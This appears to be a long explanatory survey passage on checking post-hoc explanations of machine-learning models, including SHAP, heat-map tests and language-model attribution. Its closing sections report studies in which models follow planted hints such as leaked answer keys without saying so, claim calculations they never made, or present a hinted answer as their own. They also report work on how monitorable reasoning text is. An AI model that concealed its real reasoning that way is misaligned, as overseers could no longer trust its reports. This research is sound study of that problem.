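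A score of +0.05 might seem harmless if the relevant features scored higher, but sometimes they do not. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a counterexample with two on-off inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, and never otherwise. For the input (1, 1), x₁ is therefore a sufficient reason by itself, and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known.

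Feature x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP score is zero. The irrelevant x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 0.25. Interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores here because the inputs are independent. Comparing the input with a single baseline of (0, 0) still gives x₂ a higher score than x₁, 1 against 0.5.

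Some other published counterexamples are weaker because they treat class labels as quantities. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes a classifier with three on-off inputs that returns class 1 whenever x₁ is 1, and class 0, 2 or 3 otherwise. SHAP ranks x₁ last for the input (1, 0, 0), but only because the calculation averages the class numbers, as if class 3 were three times class 1. Analysts would normally explain the probability of one class. If the output is set to 1 when the classifier returns class 1 and 0 otherwise, x₁ scores 0.5 and the other inputs score zero.

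The two-input example avoids this weakness because its outputs are real quantities. The conflict can also occur without sudden jumps in the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model whose steepness is limited, in which the relevant feature again scores zero and the irrelevant one gets a nonzero score.

### How often the rankings conflict

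Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions that turn four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no output. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. Across all functions and inputs, this happened in about 10% of cases.

They also trained decision trees on six small benchmark data sets with six to ten yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for between 3.1% and 59.4% of possible inputs, depending on the data set. In the tree with the highest rate, no irrelevant feature reached the top two, but in another tree, irrelevant features took at least two of the top three places for 25.8% of inputs. No relevant feature scored zero in any of the six trees.

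The conflict therefore also occurs outside hand-built examples, but these percentages are weak evidence of how often it would affect a bank's customers. The study counted every possible combination of features equally, including combinations that might be rare or absent in real data. The trees were also far smaller than most models that need a post-hoc explanation.

### Corrected SHAP scores

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the idea of using Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. The SHAP critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé now keep Shapley's formula and instead blame the value function, which averages the model's outputs.

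Their alternative, called "corrected SHAP scores" in the 2026 survey, gives a coalition a value of 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used the same kind of game in 1954 to measure voting power, giving a coalition a value of 1 if it has enough votes to win and 0 otherwise.

In the two-input example, x₁ guarantees the output and x₂ adds nothing, so their corrected scores are 1 and 0. For the loan applicant with low income and high debt, income and debt get 0.5 each and postcode gets 0. A corrected score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

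However, the new scores no longer divide up the prediction. They always add up to 1, so income and debt would still get 0.5 each if the tree's highest risk were 0.21 instead of 0.80. They are also never negative, so they don't show which features raised the applicant's risk and which lowered it. When the output is a number, the analyst can set a margin within which two outputs count as the same, but the scores then also depend on that margin.

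Proving that a set of features guarantees a prediction is also hard, because the proof has to rule out every exception. Vidal and Ferry name scalability as an important challenge for methods that offer such formal guarantees. For complex models, a program called nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs and outputs, and counts a set of features as sufficient if the sample contains no exception. With many features and a small sample, a set can pass simply because few or no other rows share the applicant's values and could contradict it.

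Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top three features. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for a decision tree trained on measurements of iris flowers, about 0.7 for another small tree, and zero for a network that recognised handwritten digits. The two programs measure different things, so a low overlap does not show which ranking is better.

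### Is relevance the right test?

Relevance is the better guide for someone who wants to know what determined an outcome. In the two-input example, changing x₂ would not affect the output, so a person who relied on x₂'s score of 0.25 would waste effort.

But Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores by how much knowing a feature's value changes the expected output, not by what fixed the outcome. By that definition, the 0.25 is correct, because learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. It also doesn't break the null-player axiom, because x₂ changes the expected output when it comes first in the ordering.

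Relevance can also leave out information a lender would want. The applicant with a higher income and high debt has a predicted risk of 0.20, and her debt is irrelevant to it. If her income fell, her predicted risk would rise to 0.80, whereas an applicant with low debt would stay at 0.20. SHAP's score of +0.05 for debt reflects this vulnerability, but the corrected score is zero.

In other cases, corrected scores can exaggerate a feature's importance. Suppose a bank's model refuses every low-income applicant except holders of one rare type of account. Low income alone doesn't guarantee refusal, so for a refused applicant with an ordinary account, income and account type each get a corrected score of 0.5. They would get the same scores even if only one customer in a million had the rare account. In that case, SHAP would give the account type almost no credit, which is probably closer to what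 most people mean by importance.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a paper that defends SHAP by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and the more than 34,000 citations that Lundberg and Lee's paper had received by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The citation count is weak evidence that people use SHAP scores correctly, given how often Ragodos and colleagues found the scores misinterpreted in business papers.

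Under the interventional rule, an exact score other than zero proves that the model uses the feature for at least some inputs. A zero for one person does not prove that the model ignores it. In the two-input example, x₁ scores zero at (1, 1) even though it guarantees the output by itself. But x₁ scores 0.5 at (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 0), so an analyst who checked all four inputs would see that the model uses it.

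## How can one test whether an explanation matches the model?

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation against which to check a post-hoc one. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need to estimate them. LIME's developers avoided this problem by testing it on classifiers that used no more than ten words, but a method that works on those may still fail on a large network. Researchers test explanations of larger models indirectly, by damaging the model, damaging its input or building in a known fault, and seeing whether the explanation responds as it should. There is no standard test. At a 2025 seminar that Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe in *Explainability in Focus*, one speaker reported finding, in 160 publications, nearly 250 proposed properties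 for evaluating explainable AI.

### Randomising the network's weights

If a heat map looks the same after everything a network learned has been erased, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heat map with the original after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

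Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. For comparison, the team ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, and people could easily take such outlines as a sign that the network had relied on the right object.

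The result for Integrated Gradients was less clear. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image can be seen in the map whatever the gradients are. But the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once, and the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite this as one reason for caution, since the method passes the test only if the comparison keeps the signs.

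The outcome also depends on the task. An ordinary photograph often has one main object, which a method may highlight whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, producing maps that highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

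Binder and colleagues also object that random noise does extremely well on the test, because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. Low similarity may therefore show only that a method's maps are noisy, as gradient maps are. They also object that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the grass cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. This may help to explain why Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues tested the methods by covering parts of the image instead. But the argument applies only while some layers are intact, so it cannot explain maps that stay the same when every weight is random.

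The test is therefore better at exposing a bad method than at ranking acceptable ones, and some recent papers use it only for that purpose. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and calls the test "a complementary diagnostic tool". *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied it to a new heat-map method on 100 photographs. After full randomisation, the maps had a correlation of 0.28 with the originals, and the regions selected by the two sets shared about 4% of their combined area. This is good evidence that the new method is more than an edge detector, although pure noise would have scored better.

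*Playing the network backward* (2026) used 565 photographs to test LIME and SHAP, which Adebayo and colleagues had left out of their 2018 tests. On two networks, randomisation greatly changed how LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the pixels, but the shapes in the maps stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 0.86. Both methods score patches whose borders come from the photograph, so neat outlines in such a map are not evidence that the network recognised the object.

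### Deleting the inputs that rank highest

If an explanation ranks inputs correctly by importance, deleting the top-ranked ones should change the output more than deleting others. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked inputs a few at a time, for instance by turning pixels in a photograph grey, and records how fast the output falls. Anyone who can run the model can do this test. But, as with occlusion, the output may fall because the altered photograph is unlike the training data rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

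Hooker and colleagues showed how large this problem can be. Their network correctly labelled 76.68% of ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on photographs with the same kind of damage, accuracy was 63.53%. More than four-fifths of the original drop therefore came from the damaged images being unlike the first network's training photographs, since most of the information was still there.

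They proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which works as follows:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after deleting random pixels. A good ranking should cause a larger drop.

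Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than deleting pixels at random on three collections of photographs, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad was no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The first three methods had all appeared to work when tested without retraining the model.

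Although retraining solves one problem, it tests a new network instead of the one that needed explaining. Suppose the model for the earlier bank file, which lists debt in both dollars and euros, uses only the dollar figure. An explanation that ranks the dollar figure first is correct. But if an analyst deletes that figure and retrains, the new model can use the euro figure without losing accuracy, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend deleting increasing shares of the inputs, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone.

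*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the gaps left by removed pixels can also help the new network. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a dog, the gap has the shape of a dog, and the network can use that shape to identify the image.

Smooth maps also have an advantage on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a test on small images in which removing pixels selected using DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought it level with Grad-CAM.

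Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a finished map, or processing it in similar ways, often improved a method's ROAR score, even though such processing does not use the model and so cannot add information about it. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a network can probably fill in scattered gaps more easily than one large hole. This may account for part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues had seen remove whole objects. A good ROAR score alone is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in ROAD, a variant of the test.

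Tests without retraining remain common, and their results can depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, much as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement. The paper's own tests used more methods and replacements but only partly matched those results, and it concludes that something else must also affect the scores. Until researchers identify what that is, a claim that one method beats another on deletion tests means little unless it holds for several replacements.

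### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Another way to know in advance what an explanation should show is to build a fault into the model, as LIME's developers did with the wolves and the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this more systematically in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. With the hand X-rays, for example, a network could learn to recognise children who had not reached puberty by the tag alone.

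They then checked whether the network had learned the shortcut by adding the tag to images it had put in other classes and counting how often its prediction switched to the tagged class. They called the network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

The researchers knew what a faulty network relied on, so they knew that a correct heat map for a tagged image would highlight only the tag. The table gives the average visual similarity between the actual and expected heat maps for the hand X-rays. They read scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

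| Network, shown tagged images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also to a fair extent when the network did not use it, so a developer could wrongly reject a sound model. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

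A developer who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images. To simulate this, the team compared the faulty network's maps of untagged images with the normal network's. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation, so a developer would have noticed little difference. For the other three methods it was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the team's standard, so those maps did differ. This difference would help little in practice, because the developer would have no normal network for comparison and the maps could not highlight a tag that was missing from the image.

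The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The team warned one of two groups that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning |
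|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Heat maps lowered the rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, but only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output, so the user has to suspect the shortcut before TCAV can test for it.

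The study used only images and did not include SHAP. It cites a 2021 study of text classifiers in which success depended on the task and the type of shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive, arguing in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" against unknown shortcuts. It is hard to say which view has held up better, because researchers seldom repeat each other's experiments. Stumpf and colleagues include a talk from the 2025 seminar in which the speaker made this complaint about the whole field.

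### When two methods disagree

Many analysts run several methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the sizes of the scores, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different quantities. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

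Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these answers. Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal, and these are their four leading features:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payments (+) | Late payments (+) |
| 2 | Debt ratio (+) | Debt ratio (−) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Credit history (+) |
| 4 | Credit history (+) | Age (+) |

The lists have three of four features in common, so feature agreement is 0.75. Two features have the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.5. Two have the same sign, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only late payments have both the same rank and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The last two measures compare the order of features the user selects. Late payments, debt ratio and credit history are in the same order in both lists, so both measures equal 1 for these features. The agreement between A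 and B therefore ranges from 0.25 to 1, depending on the measure.

The team compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records, German credit data, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The variation between SHAP runs described earlier should explain little of the disagreement, because the team used enough samples for the scores to settle. They could also compute KernelSHAP exactly on the criminal records, which had only seven features.

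Disagreement between methods tended to grow with the number of features. Among the top 11 words in a news sentence, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten. With photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored large patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

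Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures rates of change and the second measures contributions, so both can be correct, as in the earlier product model.

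In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the neural network's predictions about defendants. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input only 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how new it was. In 32%, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. In another 23%, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

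In the study, 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements between explanation methods. The figure covers only the 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using the method that was easiest to run, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Measures of faithfulness can disagree with one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three of them. Infidelity compares the changes in output that an explanation's scores imply with the changes that actually occur. Sufficiency measures whether the features named in an explanation preserve the output on their own, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing them changes it. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or unpaid taxes, and an applicant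 has both, but the explanation names only the bankruptcy. The model would still refuse her if the bankruptcy were the only thing on file, so the explanation is perfectly sufficient. But it would also refuse her for the unpaid taxes if the bankruptcy were removed, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness.

Sarpong and Commey advise using several metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree. They cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another. *XAI-Units* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of small unit tests, warns that when the correct explanation is unknown, most metrics show only roughly how methods compare.

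*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. Such models would be more convenient for analysts, but the methods can agree and still be wrong. Krishna and colleagues also cite research in which people built models whose explanations hid a feature the models used, so a feature's absence from an explanation does not show that the model ignores it.

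### An order of checks

Someone who can run the model might check an explanation in this order. The first five checks need no access to the model's weights.

1. Ask which output the scores explain, what reference they use and how the method fills in missing inputs. The answers rule out misreadings, such as taking a comparison with the average applicant for a comparison with approved ones.
2. Repeat the explanation several times with new random samples. If the leading features stay the same, this largely rules out sampling error as the reason for their rank. It does not show that the ranking is faithful.
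3. Change one leading feature by a realistic amount and run the model again. If the output stays the same, that rules out advising the applicant to make this change alone. The feature may still matter in combination with others, like the bankruptcy and the unpaid taxes.
4. Delete the leading features together, then delete the same number at random, and try at least two replacement values. If the random deletions change the output just as much, the test gives no support to the ranking. If they change it less, chance becomes an unlikely explanation, but unnatural inputs could still be distorting the result.
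5. Run a second method that answers the same question. A clear disagreement rules out presenting either list as the only explanation. Agreement rules out very little, because the two methods may share a faulty assumption.
6. For a heat map, randomise all the weights in a copy of the network and draw the map again. If it hardly changes, it should not count as evidence of what the network learned. If it changes completely, the method may be sound or merely noisy.
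7. Test any suspected shortcut directly by adding it to inputs that lack it and counting how often the prediction switches. If it almost never does, that rules out heavy reliance on this shortcut for inputs like those tested, but the model may still use one that nobody has thought of.

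## Do these methods explain language models?

The bank's credit model had a fixed list of features and returned one number. A language model takes in text of varying length and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a score for every possible next token before the program picks one. To use SHAP on a language model, an analyst therefore has to decide what the players are, what replaces a missing word, and which number represents the answer.

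### Words as players

*llmSHAP* (2025), a method for applying Shapley values to language models, accepts tokens, sentences or concepts in the prompt as players. This choice can change the explanation. In an invented example, a model rates the review "The service was not bad" at 0.7 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The rating is 0.4 without "bad", 0.1 without "not" and 0.5 without either word. The Shapley values are then +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". A reader might conclude that "bad" hardly mattered, although removing it lowers the rating from 0.7 to 0.4. If the analyst treats "not bad" as one player, its value is +0.20, which is closer to how people understand the phrase.

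Deleting "not" from the review leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "service" leaves a sentence that hardly anyone would write. Some methods replace a word with a blank or a fixed substitute instead of deleting it. *Shapley in Context* (2026), for example, applies baseline Shapley values to financial text. Whatever the replacement, the scores depend partly on how the model responds to text unlike its training data, as they do with interventional SHAP.

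The analyst must also reduce the answer to a single number. The simplest option is the model's score for one token, such as "yes", but this leaves the rest of a long answer unexplained. The experiments in *llmSHAP* instead compare the answer to each shortened prompt with the answer to the full prompt, using a measure of similarity in meaning. A word scores highly if removing it makes the answer less similar to the original. But such a measure may rate "the loan should be approved" and "the loan should not be approved" as similar, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

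Most language models choose each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A word with no influence could then get a nonzero score, which would break the null-player axiom. *llmSHAP* addresses this by averaging several answers per coalition, which multiplies the computation needed.

A prompt of 300 words has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ coalitions, and the model must write a new answer for each one. Even a sample of 5,000 coalitions would take about seven hours if the model took five seconds per answer and wrote them one at a time. Grouping the words into 15 sentences reduces the number of coalitions to 32,768, but the explanation then applies to whole sentences rather than individual words.

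*AgentSHAP* (2025) scores tools instead of words, so there are fewer items to test. It explains agents, which are language models that can call programs such as a calculator or a search engine. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and scores each tool by how much it brings the answer closer to the one the agent gave with all of them. With eight tools, testing about half the subsets takes 130 runs instead of 256. But with 20 tools, testing half would take about 524,000 runs.

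*TokenSHAP* (2024) describes an earlier method that samples coalitions of prompt tokens. It reports that the method aligns better with human judgments than existing methods and is more faithful and consistent. Alignment with human judgments measures only how plausible an explanation seems to people.

### Video, question and answer choices

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of scoring a long answer, because the model only has to choose a letter. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used Shapley values to study six models that answer such questions about videos. Their method works as follows:

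1. Treat every video frame and every word, number or punctuation mark as a player.
2. Pick a coalition. Set all the pixels of the missing frames to zero, and replace the missing words with blank space.
3. Run the model and record its score for each answer letter.
4. Repeat this for 5,000 coalitions, and estimate each player's Shapley value for the score of the correct letter.
5. Ignoring plus and minus signs, add up the values separately for the video, the question and the answer choices. Divide each sum by the total to get its share.

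The table shows the average shares for 50 questions from EgoSchema, a collection of first-person videos. The questions are meant to require watching the whole video. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Frames | Video | Question | Answer choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 33% | 58% | 20% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 36% | 44% | 36% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 18% | 71% | 56% |
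| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 15% | 70% | 72% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 13% | 75% | 48% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 56% | 70% |

The answer choices had the largest share for every model. In one example, nouns that differed between the wrong choices, such as "hat" and "chair", raised the score of the correct letter, while "bamboo strips", which appeared in every choice, lowered it. Pollard and Wray take this as evidence that the model used differences in wording to choose among the answers.

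They also removed each part of the input and measured accuracy directly. Without the question, four of the six models did slightly better on EgoSchema and the other two did slightly worse, but no score changed by more than three questions out of 50. The models could apparently match a video to an answer without being given the question. This supports Pollard and Wray's conclusion that multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of whether a model understands a video.

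The paper's claim that the models underuse video needs more caution. For LLaVA-Video, the video and the question each had a 15% share, but removing the video lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, while removing the question raised it by four. The shares measure how far each part moved the score in either direction, and a part can move the score a lot without changing which answer letter scores highest.

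Individual frames also scored low in the models that received many of them. Neighbouring frames often look almost the same, so they would have to share the credit for what they show. But sampling error may raise the video's total, because a frame with no influence can still get a small score by chance, and these errors cannot cancel out when the scores' signs are ignored. This could account for some of VideoLLaMA3's 30%.

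The shares also depend on the test. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong answers, the average contribution of each word in the answer choices fell, while the contributions of video frames and question words rose.

### The model's own account

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer ask the chatbot. The reply is a post-hoc explanation in the sense used here, but it comes from the same model that gave the answer. It can be fluent and detailed, and it takes almost no effort to get.

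Researchers at Anthropic compared one such explanation with what had happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They used a technique called circuit tracing. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million simpler units replace some of the network's neurons. (Anthropic calls these units features, but they are internal parts of the model, not inputs.) The units often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a sum that ends in 5. The researchers then traced which units activated which others on the way to an output.

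When the model added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which it "carried the 1".

The researchers also tested whether the unit for adding 6 and 9 affected the model's output. It was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, where the year was 1959 plus the volume number, 36. When they replaced it with the unit for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses such units to add, although it comes from a different prompt.

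Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from the explanations in its training text, which it imitates. It learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to make its predictions more accurate, and nothing required the resulting method to resemble those explanations. When a user asks how it got 95, the model writes a likely continuation of the conversation, so it describes the school method, by far the most common account of such a sum. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation can come from different processes.

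### Reasoning written before the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. There is more reason to treat this text, called a chain of thought, as part of the computation than a post-hoc explanation, because the model takes it as input when it produces the answer. But the answer may have been determined before the reasoning was written, in which case the text only justifies it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes testing this by cutting the reasoning short to see whether the answer changes, or by inserting an error to see whether the rest of the text follows it.

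Circuit tracing has found cases where a model's written reasoning matches its internal steps and cases where it doesn't. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an internal step that matched Claude's written reasoning when it worked out the square root of 0.64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When the prompt hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

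Researchers can also use hints to test reasoning text without looking inside the model. In a large experiment published in 2025, Anthropic researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The hints included an expert's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, and information from a leaked answer key. For cases in which the hint had influenced the answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning text mentioned it. The text did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it.

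In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% when the hint was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

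These rates do not show that newer models explain themselves better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit and he used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates also depend on how acknowledgments are identified. The figures above come from a language model that read the reasoning text, while a second procedure, which began with a keyword search, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9% respectively.

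Most users read the final answer but not the reasoning text. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the answers and the reasoning text for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of 10,506 hint-following cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

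The search could miss a paraphrase or count a word such as "pattern" that had nothing to do with the hint. The reasoning texts were also much longer than the answers, which gave them more chances to contain a keyword. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used the keywords in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 final answers.

### When the reasoning has to be written down

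Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including the more recent GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. A complex hint gave a rule, such as an arithmetic problem, that the model had to work out to find the hinted answer.

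All eleven models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. For two other models, the difference was only three points. When the hints were complex, most models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint about as often as they chose that answer with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it almost always mentioned them in its reasoning text.

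This fits an earlier argument by Emmons and colleagues, whose experiment Dhoot and colleagues were repeating. If a model cannot work something out without writing down the steps, the steps have to appear in the text. Reasoning text should therefore be better evidence for a long calculation than for a quick judgment that the model could have made without it. However, Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the results. A model might be able to decode a complex hint without writing down the steps, but be less likely to follow a hint that it has to reason about.

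Necessity also cannot be the whole explanation, because the models often mentioned hints they could have decoded without writing anything. Training also seems to matter. Dhoot and colleagues compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 released at successive stages of training. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own.

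Results from prompts with planted hints may not apply to ordinary prompts, which seldom contain them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions without hints. It looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were faithful more often than others, but not always.

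Other researchers ask whether a self-explanation is useful even if it is not an exact account. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) proposes showing people a question and the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and asking them to predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) runs a similar test with a second model as the predictor, for instance on heart disease data. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. They also contained information about the model's behaviour that an outside observer did not have.

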